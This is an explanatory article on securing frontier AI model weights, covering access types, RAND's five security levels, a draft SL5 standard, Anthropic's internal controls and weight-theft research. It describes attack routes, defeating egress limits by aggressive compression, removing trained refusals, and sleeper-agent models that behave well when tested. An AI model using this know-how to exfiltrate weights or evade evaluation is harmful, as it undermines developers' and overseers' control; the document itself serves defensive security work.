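# Who may see AI model weights and code: access controls as a national-security measure

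## What is being protected, and the kinds of access to it

Access controls on AI models are the rules, contracts and technical barriers that decide who may use a model, who may look inside it and who may hold a copy. Companies have always had a commercial reason for them, because a model that cost a hundred million dollars to train is worth stealing. Since about 2023, governments and security researchers have added a public reason, which is that a copy of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) might help a terrorist group develop a biological weapon or give a rival state the benefit of years of work. The controls are mostly ordinary information security, but the thing they protect is unusual, and an unusually large number of parties have some claim to see it.

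### Weights, code and know-how

A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude consists of a very long list of numbers and a program that does arithmetic with them. The numbers start out more or less random. During training, the program predicts what comes next in an enormous amount of text, and after each batch it adjusts the numbers to make its predictions a little better. The final numbers are the model's weights, and they contain whatever the model has learned, from French grammar to organic chemistry. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine the model's outputs".

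The size of a model's file depends on how many weights it has. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, takes up about 140 gigabytes, and a model with a trillion weights would take up two terabytes. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American policy research organization RAND put frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow considerably. Two terabytes fit on a portable drive and take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that protecting a single file of model weights took up almost half of his working time.

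Making the file is another matter. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and those are figures for models of 2023; the computing power that goes into frontier training has since grown roughly fivefold a year. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND's estimate is less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word, and four of them make about three words). At that price someone with a stolen copy of GPT-4 could generate more than 15 trillion tokens before spending what OpenAI spent on training it. (The report also converts the price to $0.0065 per word, which should be per thousand words.)

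Running the weights requires software that implements the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. The architecture is much harder to keep secret than the weights because it is small, many engineers have to know it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. Training code is the software that produced the weights, including whatever prepares the data and spreads the work over thousands of chips. Developers also use internal tooling to test their models, monitor them and serve them to customers. Training data is an asset too, but RAND set it aside because much of it comes from public sources or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

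What the staff know also needs protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may be a new architecture, a better way of cleaning data, a method for refining a model after its main training, or a trick that makes it cheaper to run. The same insight often exists in several places, each open to a different kind of theft. A training recipe, for example, can be in the code, in an internal document and in the heads of the people who devised it. A valuable insight can also be small. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is compact enough that experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call.

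A thief can use stolen weights immediately, without doing any research, but they are only one model, which will become outdated. Stolen know-how can be applied to every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that turned raw text predictors into usable assistants. A rival who obtained it before publication would have had nothing to deploy, but would have had an advantage in each later generation of models. Only a rival with enough chips, data and engineers could have used it this way, so the danger from leaked know-how varies much more from thief to thief than the danger from leaked weights does. The advantage can be large, since better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

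### Use, inspection and custody

Suppose a government tester wants to know whether a new model could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. Three different arrangements would count as giving the tester "access".

In the first, the tester has *use access*. The tester uses an account issued by the developer to send prompts to the developer's servers and read the replies. The developer may switch off some of its filters, but it can still log every prompt and close the account at any time. Commercial customers ordinarily have this kind of access too. In an October 2023 statement quoted by VentureBeat, OpenAI said that it gives outsiders access to its most capable models through this kind of interface to keep control of the weights and source code. This control is imperfect because a customer can copy some of a model's ability by training a second model on its answers (distillation).

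A tester who can only send prompts cannot always tell why a model responded as it did. A model that refuses may be unable to help, or it may have learned not to. A model that gives a harmless answer may have recognized that it is being tested, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as increasingly common. The tester might therefore ask for *inspection access*, which is permission to examine the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and answer) or to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses and then see what it can do. This work happens on the developer's machines, and the weights stay there.

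Whether the weights stay on the developer's systems during inspection depends on the software between them and the person inspecting them. Someone who can freely read every weight can also copy every weight, so unrestricted inspection is effectively custody. RAND observes that most work with weights does not require such freedom, and that developers can therefore put copy-resistant interfaces in front of them. Inspection still carries a risk that use does not, because a tester who spends a month inside a developer's systems will learn a fair amount about how the model works and keep that knowledge after leaving.

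The last possibility is *custody*, in which the tester takes a copy of the weights to a government laboratory and runs it there. The government may reasonably want this because the test questions are secret or because it doesn't want the company to watch how it tests. But the developer can no longer see what anyone does with the model or withdraw it, and the weights can now be stolen from a second site. There is some precedent for custody by an outsider. OpenAI said in the same statement that Microsoft, its technology partner, was the only other company to which it distributed unreleased weights.

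Official language often blurs these distinctions. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary framework for developers to give the US government "access to covered frontier models" for up to 30 days, subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. That phrase could cover both a tester who queries a model through an account and one who holds a copy of its weights. The security requirements would matter far more for the tester who holds the weights.

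### The arguments for restriction

People who want tight control over weights tend to give several reasons together, but these reasons rest on different assumptions and don't all apply to the same models.

The simplest reason to protect model weights is cost. For the price of a break-in, a thief gets what the developer paid for in chips, data and research. By RAND's account, the thief then needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. Computing power is a real constraint for anyone who wants to serve a frontier model to millions of users, but hardly for a criminal group that wants a few thousand answers. A state short of chips could also work around it. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, points out that Chinese developers could distill a stolen model into smaller ones that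 are cheap to run, and so get past American limits on chip sales.

The cost argument depends on a gap between the stolen model and the best one the thief could download for free. Some people doubted that gap in 2023. William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat that it was already "too late" to worry about leaks because capable weights were freely available, and Clinton agreed that the open models of the day did not pose the risks that concerned Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for military-grade secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, but even he conceded that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe behind it would not help China much. The argument is strongest for models well ahead of anything public, which usually means models that a company has not yet released.

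A second reason to protect the weights is that whoever steals them can escape the developer's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate from the weights, such as the filters that screen prompts and answers, the logs, and the staff who ban abusive accounts, so they don't restrict a thief. Others are trained into the model, which learns to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals out again. Executive Order 14110 was written on the same assumption. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", one that could pose a serious risk to security, applied even where the developer had added technical safeguards against misuse.

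How much the loss of safeguards matters depends on how much harm they were preventing. Theft adds less risk than it seems to if a patient user can already talk the hosted model out of its refusals, and none if the model has no dangerous capabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, grants the second point in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), where he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. For the strongest models, developers themselves have thought the safeguards mattered. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

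A leaked file cannot be recalled. RAND knows of one leading model that leaked irretrievably, or two on a looser count, and cites Meta's first Llama model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Deliberate publication has the same effect. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once weights are public. The fact that a leak is irreversible doesn't show that it does harm. Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2 four months after the first Llama leaked, which suggests that the leak had not hurt the company much. Irreversibility matters when people are unsure how dangerous a model is, because a developer that waits can still publish later but cannot undo publication. It matters less over time, because a leaked model stays the same while leading models improve.

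The argument that gets the most attention in Washington concerns the American lead over China. Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, because a country that was far behind could use it to develop its successor and catch up. He also thinks that a lead of one or two years would give the leader time for safety work, but a lead of one or two months would not. To the objection that strict security slows a company down, he answers that American labs would keep an advantage at 90 percent of full speed but would have none if they leaked everything.

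The case for using access controls to preserve an American lead depends on three conditions. First, the lead must exist, and The Cipher Brief's piece cites expert estimates of only seven to ten months. Second, the lead must lie mainly in things that can be copied, rather than in chips, electricity and people. Aschenbrenner, like Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, suggests that know-how is the more lasting advantage, so guarding the weights alone would protect only part of the lead. Third, the listener must want the United States to stay ahead, which an official in Washington will accept more readily than one in Delhi or Paris. Amodei states this aim fairly openly. His primary worry is that authoritarian governments will build models stronger than American ones, whether or not they publish the weights.

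Tampering differs from the other kinds of access because the intruder need not take anything. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* describes how altered or "poisoned" weights can make a model's output wrong or dangerous. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models, which behave well under evaluation and badly later. The Cipher Brief's piece raises the possibility that China could use such methods against systems intended for American infrastructure or defense. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 forum post, argues that sabotage would be enough to cause a catastrophe even without theft.

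Theft and sabotage require different defenses. A cap on how fast data can leave the building helps against someone stealing two terabytes but not against someone changing a few megabytes in place. A digital fingerprint of the finished file will reveal later changes to it, but not tampering during training. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft and copying, not the integrity of the model, while under Executive Order 14110 the government asked companies about both. Sabotage succeeds only if the change gets past the developer's testing and the model is used for something important. Restricting who may alter the weights matters as much for a model that anyone may read as for a secret one.

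### How weights became a national-security question

In 2023 RAND published an interim report on the security of model weights. It listed about 40 distinct ways to steal them, from bribed employees and stolen passwords to physical break-ins, and described these as methods attackers already used. Sella Nevo, one of its authors, told VentureBeat it was "eminently plausible" that models would have significant national-security importance within two years, though current models were not the worry. The final version, published in May 2024, drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff at the leading AI companies. It also defined five security levels, which gave companies and officials a common vocabulary. The highest level is a defense against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

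Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, brought weights into federal policy. It directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies the country needs in an emergency, to require reports from companies developing potential dual-use foundation models. The reports had to cover who owned and possessed the weights, what physical and digital protections they had, and how the company guarded the training process against sophisticated attackers. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The order required companies to report their security measures but not to improve them.

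Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay was much less measured. He compared the labs to the physicists of 1939 and 1940 who resisted Leo Szilard's pleas to keep their fission results secret. By his account, Enrico Fermi reluctantly kept quiet about graphite, which left a German measurement error uncorrected and sent the German bomb project down the wrong path. He wanted fully isolated data centers, vetted staff and government help, arguing that private firms could not hold off a determined intelligence service alone. He considered protecting know-how more urgent than protecting weights, predicting that the labs would leak their key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but the prediction is hard to check because a successful theft may leave no public trace. Much of his evidence about the labs was anecdotal, such as party gossip and screens visible through office windows,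 but his list of what state hackers had already done to better-defended targets was more substantial.

President Trump rescinded Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan later that year favored light regulation. Others continued to call for stronger security. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposed sorting models by danger, leaving the low-risk ones alone and treating the riskiest models and the methods for building them as state secrets. A more modest bipartisan proposal in Congress, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have the National Security Agency write a security playbook for highly sensitive systems.

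Order 14409 renewed the government's involvement in 2026. The 2023 order had required information about how companies guarded their weights, whereas the new one invites companies to give officials access to their models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's cybersecurity provisions as stopping short of formal licensing. The security of the weights remains a concern. According to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the *Financial Times* reported on December 4, 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is enough to keep out criminal gangs but not a capable state.

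### Whose access is in dispute

Discussions of access often involve four groups. The first is a developer's own staff, who need weights and code to do their jobs, and this group now includes AI agents working inside the company's systems. Meta, for instance, committed in 2023 to restrict its unreleased frontier weights to people "whose job function requires" them. The second is the home government, which for most of the leading companies is that of the United States. The third is allied governments and foreign regulators, which are responsible for people who use models built in another country. The fourth is the public, which includes paying customers, who have use access, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model, who has custody of it.

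## RAND's five security levels and the draft standard for the highest

The risk of giving someone access to a model depends partly on which thieves the developer can keep out. The usual scale for this comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five classes of attacker and worked out what a developer would need to stop each one.

### How RAND made the scale

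RAND classifies attacks by operational capacity, which covers the money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access behind an operation. The classes run from OC1, for amateurs, to OC5, for the few operations that the world's most capable states care about most. RAND classifies operations rather than organizations, so a skilled hacker group counts as OC2 when it is looking for easy victims and may count as OC3 when it targets a specific one. By definition, each class has every capacity of the classes below it, though real attackers don't always fit this order. OC3 includes both disgruntled employees and criminal syndicates, which differ in most respects but take about the same investment to defend against.

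*Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to get at the weights, called attack vectors. Many are familiar, such as stolen passwords and flaws in outdated software. Others include bribery, tampering with a supplier's equipment, picking up electromagnetic signals from a computer, and armed break-ins. The list includes an attack if there was a documented real case, if several experts reported secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. One real case is the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords. It began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

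RAND then asked its experts to rate how feasible each attack was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score represents the chance that a single operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. Because the score covers only one operation, the risk from repeated attempts can be considerable even when the score is low. If an attack has a 5 percent chance of working, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 percent, of succeeding at least once.

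The scores are rough centers of expert opinion rather than strict averages, because most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks and some answered in words or ranges. RAND overrode experts who called an attack infeasible when there were known cases of it. Opinions were close on ordinary hacking and on the three weaker classes of attacker. They diverged on the methods of intelligence services, particularly side channels (reading secrets from a machine's timing, power use or emissions) and large stocks of zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about). The estimates are therefore least reliable for intelligence services, the attackers that worry governments most.

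RAND used the scores to assign each defense to the lowest security level whose class of attacker scored above 1 for the attack being defended against. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company worried only about criminals could reasonably ignore those eight. RAND then adjusted the lists of defenses in further rounds with the experts, partly to add redundancy.

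### The five levels

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The examples in the table are a small selection from RAND's lists.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; a log of who accessed what; basic security training |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops; hardware security keys; mandatory outside reviews |
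| SL3 | OC3: criminal syndicates, terrorist organizations, insiders | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying; approval by more than one person; tests by an elite outside team |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state hackers | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave; confidential computing; no personal devices near the machines |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; hardware and software only from in-house or extremely reliable suppliers |

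SL1 and SL2 consist of good corporate security, thoroughly applied. Neither is meant to stop a company's own employees, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. From SL3 upward, the defender assumes that the attacker already has some unexpected access, and so needs several independent layers of defense in case one fails. RAND suggests two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4 the defender also relies on hardware instead of software at the critical points. In confidential computing, for example, a chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of itself.

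RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of its class. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

The experts disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that a company can secure its weights only if the number of people with access is in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The copy-resistant interfaces that RAND recommends would make that number less important. The experts also argued heatedly about limiting how fast data can leave.

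RAND did not intend the lists as a standard for certifying companies. A developer may meet a level's goal by other means, or implement every item and still be insecure.

### A draft standard for SL5

In March 2026 a nonprofit called the SL5 Task Force published the first detailed attempt at a standard for RAND's top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker more concretely than RAND's definition does. The attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of anything public, and spends several years and up to $1 billion on one operation. The acknowledgments name Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, but this does not imply that they endorse the standard.

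The draft is an "overlay" on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many entries in the catalogue leave details for the user to fill in. For instance, one tells organizations to rescreen their staff at intervals they choose, and the overlay specifies those intervals. Companies that already use the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 would add. Version 0.1 covers only measures with long lead times, such as shielded buildings and redesigned chips, because companies need to start work on these well in advance. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

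The weights would sit inside two barriers. The outer one would surround a network with no connection to the outside world, on which the company would develop, train and run its most sensitive models. Within that network, the machines that need to read the weights directly would be kept in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Hardware at the edge of each enclave would limit how fast data can leave.

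The cap works because weights are large and most useful outputs are small. Thiergart and colleagues leave the figure to each company. At one megabit per second, for example, two terabytes of weights would take about six months to get out, while text could still leave at roughly 30,000 tokens a second. The cap is much less convenient for training across several sites, because the sites have to exchange updates about as large as the model. Under the draft, anything over the cap must travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible.

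Chips have the longest lead time. The draft calls for AI chips that can block access by the computer they are plugged into, so that an intruder who controls the computer still cannot read the weights. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of that protection, and commercial chipmakers do not plan for physical attacks. Customers have to ask for these protections while the chip is still being designed.

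### Entry, log-in and vetting under the draft

Every machine and desk connected to the isolated network must be in a "Red Zone", a room built to some of the rules that US intelligence agencies apply to rooms for secret material. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and it is shielded against stray radio signals. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors and may not bring wireless devices, cameras or microphones.

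Thiergart and colleagues sort all jobs into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, but everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and visiting technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout. Two authorized people must be present at all times. The draft describes the outer network as a place for everyday research, with terminals in offices in cities like San Francisco. All of those terminals are in Red Zones, so the draft, read literally, would require a company to clear most of its researchers for SenL-5 or assign them escorts.

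Even people allowed into the room cannot use the weights freely. Companies decide which sensitive operations need two people's approval, giving priority to those that involve the weights or the encryption keys protecting them. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian. The system should enforce the rule technically, for example by splitting a key so that neither person holds all of it. Researchers cannot type commands inside an enclave. They submit code, which must pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it runs there. The chips must also verify one another's identity before exchanging data, so that an intruder cannot add a machine. A model that writes and runs its own experiments does so outside the enclaves, in a confined environment with few privileges.

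Vetting starts with a questionnaire for all staff, which the draft calls a "Private SF-86" after the long form that applicants for US security clearances fill in. The company may check the answers only against sources that a private employer can lawfully use. For the top two levels, it also interviews candidates and their references. It rescreens staff every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Staff obligations also increase with the level. SenL-3 staff must report foreign contacts, SenL-4 staff must give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff accept restrictions on what they do after they leave.

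A private vetting scheme is needed because government clearances would suit these companies badly. Thiergart, in the talk *Security* (2025), called US clearances too slow for the industry and noted that many of its technical staff, some perhaps in irreplaceable positions, are not US citizens. But a company can't search intelligence files for a candidate's links to a foreign intelligence service. The draft describes private vetting as inherently limited and lists as an open question whether it can ever suffice for SL5 without government help. It also leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state, or reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned.

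The standard is still a preliminary draft. According to Thiergart's profile at MATS, an AI safety research program, her team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. A later essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put the frontier companies broadly at SL3. A *Financial Times* report of December 4, 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which suggests that their security has improved little since those earlier estimates, while their models have become far more capable.

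According to Faisal, the newspaper got the ratings from two people familiar with the matter. Reuters said it could not verify the report. The critics who spoke on the record were former officials. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to", a remark also quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026).

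Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, but it affects some conclusions more than others. Outsiders can often see that a company lacks a security measure, and this can be enough to show that it is below SL4 or SL5. For example, if a company serves a model over the internet, that copy of the weights is not on a completely isolated network. Published policies and former employees' accounts also reveal gaps.

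Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has reached SL3 or narrowly missed it. That depends on how many people can reach the weights, whether the approval rules work, and whether someone has left a spare copy on a poorly guarded server, which can undo all the other precautions. RAND's measures for SL3 include tests by an outside team that can see the system's design and code, so a rating made without that access lacks some of the evidence the scale relies on. A single rating for a whole company can also hide differences in security within it. RAND treats training, research, internal use, public service and copies run by other organizations as separate environments, and a company may guard some of them better than others.

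The parties disagree less than it seems about states. According to Faisal, Anthropic conceded in a risk report in August 2026 that its safeguards were not yet meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state hackers armed with new chains of zero-days. The company thought that every other frontier developer fell short in the same way. Anthropic thus disputes how RAND reached its rating, but not the conclusion that a capable state could probably get in. (Anthropic's internal controls on access to weights are a subject of their own.)

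A realistic attack would be better evidence of security than a rating. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and the credentials of real employees. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

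The companies have begun to hire people who know how intelligence services work, a measure on RAND's list for SL4. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported in November that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA.

### The record of weight theft

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That statement does not cover leaks, such as those of Meta's first Llama model and a Mistral model. Other kinds of break-ins have continued since. In September 2026, someone in a bug-hunting program used Anthropic's model to get into OpenAI's product, according to Rao (2026) in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. The intrusion became public partly because the program's purpose was to find and report flaws.

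A spy has an incentive to keep the theft secret. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a state that runs a stolen model in secret gives the owner little reason to look for a thief. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

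Companies that do discover a break-in may also keep quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. The company told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of it only from press reports the following year, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). The hacker took design details but apparently no training data or algorithms. If the stolen material had been more valuable, the company would have had even more reason to avoid publicity.

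The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no state has stolen model weights. If a successful theft by a state had a one-in-five chance of becoming public within two years, two years without news would reduce the odds that such a theft had happened by only a fifth. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against theft by criminals, who would probably try to sell the weights, demand a ransom or post them online, and so would be noticed sooner.

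It also does not show that the defenses work against states. On December 4, the day of the *Financial Times* report, the *New York Times* reported that hackers with suspected links to China had breached several US agencies. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the targets included sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. If state hackers can reach those networks, a company at SL3 should not expect to keep them out. This does not establish whether they have tried to take its weights, or succeeded.

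### The cost to research

Security at the higher levels is expensive, and most of the people who recommend it admit that it would slow research. RAND expected SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience far more than the levels below it. Rosen wants companies to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees near sensitive information. Mehta notes that these steps could delay new models. Copying all of the government's methods would be worse. Thiergart thinks that dividing information among small groups, as the government does, would reduce AI companies' productivity too much to be practical, and that few engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data center.

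Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends only SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological or chemical weapons. SL2 does not protect against criminal syndicates or a company's own employees. Google DeepMind grants that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging, but argues that society could adapt and automated defenses could improve, so the "costs to innovation" of more security are probably not justified. This argument depends on society having time to adapt after a theft, which is doubtful for a weapon that spreads by itself. The general principle of weighing security against its burden on innovation is sounder, since a model barely better than one anyone can download doesn't need SL5. RAND leaves open which models need which level.

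Nevo gives two reasons not to leave the choice to the companies. If a foreign power steals or sabotages a model, most of the harm is to people outside the company, so a company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on prevention. And a company that spends heavily while its rivals don't will fall behind them. Gekker and colleagues therefore call for public funding for measures that no single company could justify commercially.

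Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities, which the government would own and operate with private partners, would cost tens of billions of dollars. The wider program to make SL5 achievable would take two to three years and begin with small pilot sites that could run models but not train them.

Nevo's main answer to the worry about speed is to develop the defenses now but use them only once a model is dangerous enough to need them. The government and industry would design the chips, test the buildings and work out the vetting. Meanwhile, companies would carry on as usual. Nevo calls this "optionality", and the SL5 Task Force uses the same word for its own goal. Until the defenses are used, the plan mostly requires money and the time of scarce security engineers.

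The research slowdown would come later, when a company moved its work behind the barriers, and by then it might be less severe. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company whose models do most of its research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and could more easily do without an internet connection. Their draft also lets experiments run quickly outside the enclaves, where code does not need a full human review.

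With optionality, someone must still decide when to switch the protection on, and whoever decides will face the same competition that discourages security spending today. The task force allows six months for the change even if everything is ready, and the weights would be less well protected until then.

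## Anthropic's limits on who inside the company can reach the weights

Anthropic tightened its controls over its own staff in May 2025, when it released its Claude Opus 4 model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy dating from 2023, required stronger protection, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable but could not rule this out, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

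Some ASL-3 protections are filters that stop customers from getting dangerous help from the model, and the rest protect the weights from theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) mentions more than 100 new security controls and describes four in some detail.

### The controls of May 2025

Two-party authorization applies to any employee who needs access to the weights. The employee logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited time. Anthropic had already discussed the idea in *Frontier model security*, a July 2023 post. In October 2024 it planned to end standing access to the weights, and it keeps those plans on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

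Under this rule, one stolen password or one bribed employee should not be enough to reach the weights. The rule also helps the people watching for intruders, because legitimate access comes with a stated reason, so other access stands out. It adds less protection if the second person reviews requests carelessly. The 2025 report gives no figures for how many employees can make or approve requests, or how often approvers refuse them.

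Anthropic allows only programs on an approved list to run on company computers, a control known as binary allowlisting. If an employee opens a malicious attachment, the program inside it should fail to start. Anthropic claims only that this helps block less sophisticated malware. An approved program with a security flaw will still run.

Someone who could secretly change the software around the weights might be able to read them without permission. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews for some changes to that code, a cryptographic signature on every change, and a designated team for each critical part. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

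Many security-conscious companies already use controls like these. Anthropic's remaining control caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The company describes this control as more unusual and experimental.

### How the egress limit works

If a model has a trillion weights, or two terabytes, and its machines can send out no more than 100 kilobytes a second, copying the whole file out would take 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>5</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 231 days. Copying at that rate would use the entire allowance and leave nothing for legitimate traffic, so a real theft would have to be either slower or conspicuous.

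The delay gives defenders time to notice the theft. If they have a 1 percent chance of noticing on any given day, a thief who needs 231 days has a chance of 0.99<sup>231</sup>, or about 10 percent, of finishing undetected. If the thief can first compress the weights to a sixteenth of their size, the copy takes about 14.5 days, and the chance of finishing undetected rises to about 86 percent.

In 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outgoing network traffic preliminary and did not publish the rate. It expected to lower them over time until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. Setting the limits also had the benefit of making engineers find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic saw the work as preparation for isolated networks, in case those became necessary. Limits on network traffic do not prevent an employee from carrying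 the weights out on a drive.

### Compressing weights in order to steal them

The sixteenfold figure comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026), which points out that a thief can compress a model much further than its owner would. Developers compress models to cut running costs, but seldom below a quarter of the original size, because the compressed model must still work well and run fast. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy, rebuild it after the theft and repair it with some extra training.

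Brown and colleagues tried this on two small open-weight models from the Qwen2 family. They cut the storage for each weight from 16 bits to between about 0.5 and 3 bits, then rebuilt the models and trained them briefly. The scores below are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | Score after repair | Original score |
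|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 billion weights | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion weights | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 70.5 |

In the main result, the smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is just under 14. The repair used a billion tokens of text, about a seven-thousandth of the model's original training data. To check that the repair wasn't simply teaching the model from scratch, they gave the same training to a model with random weights, which scored no better than guessing.

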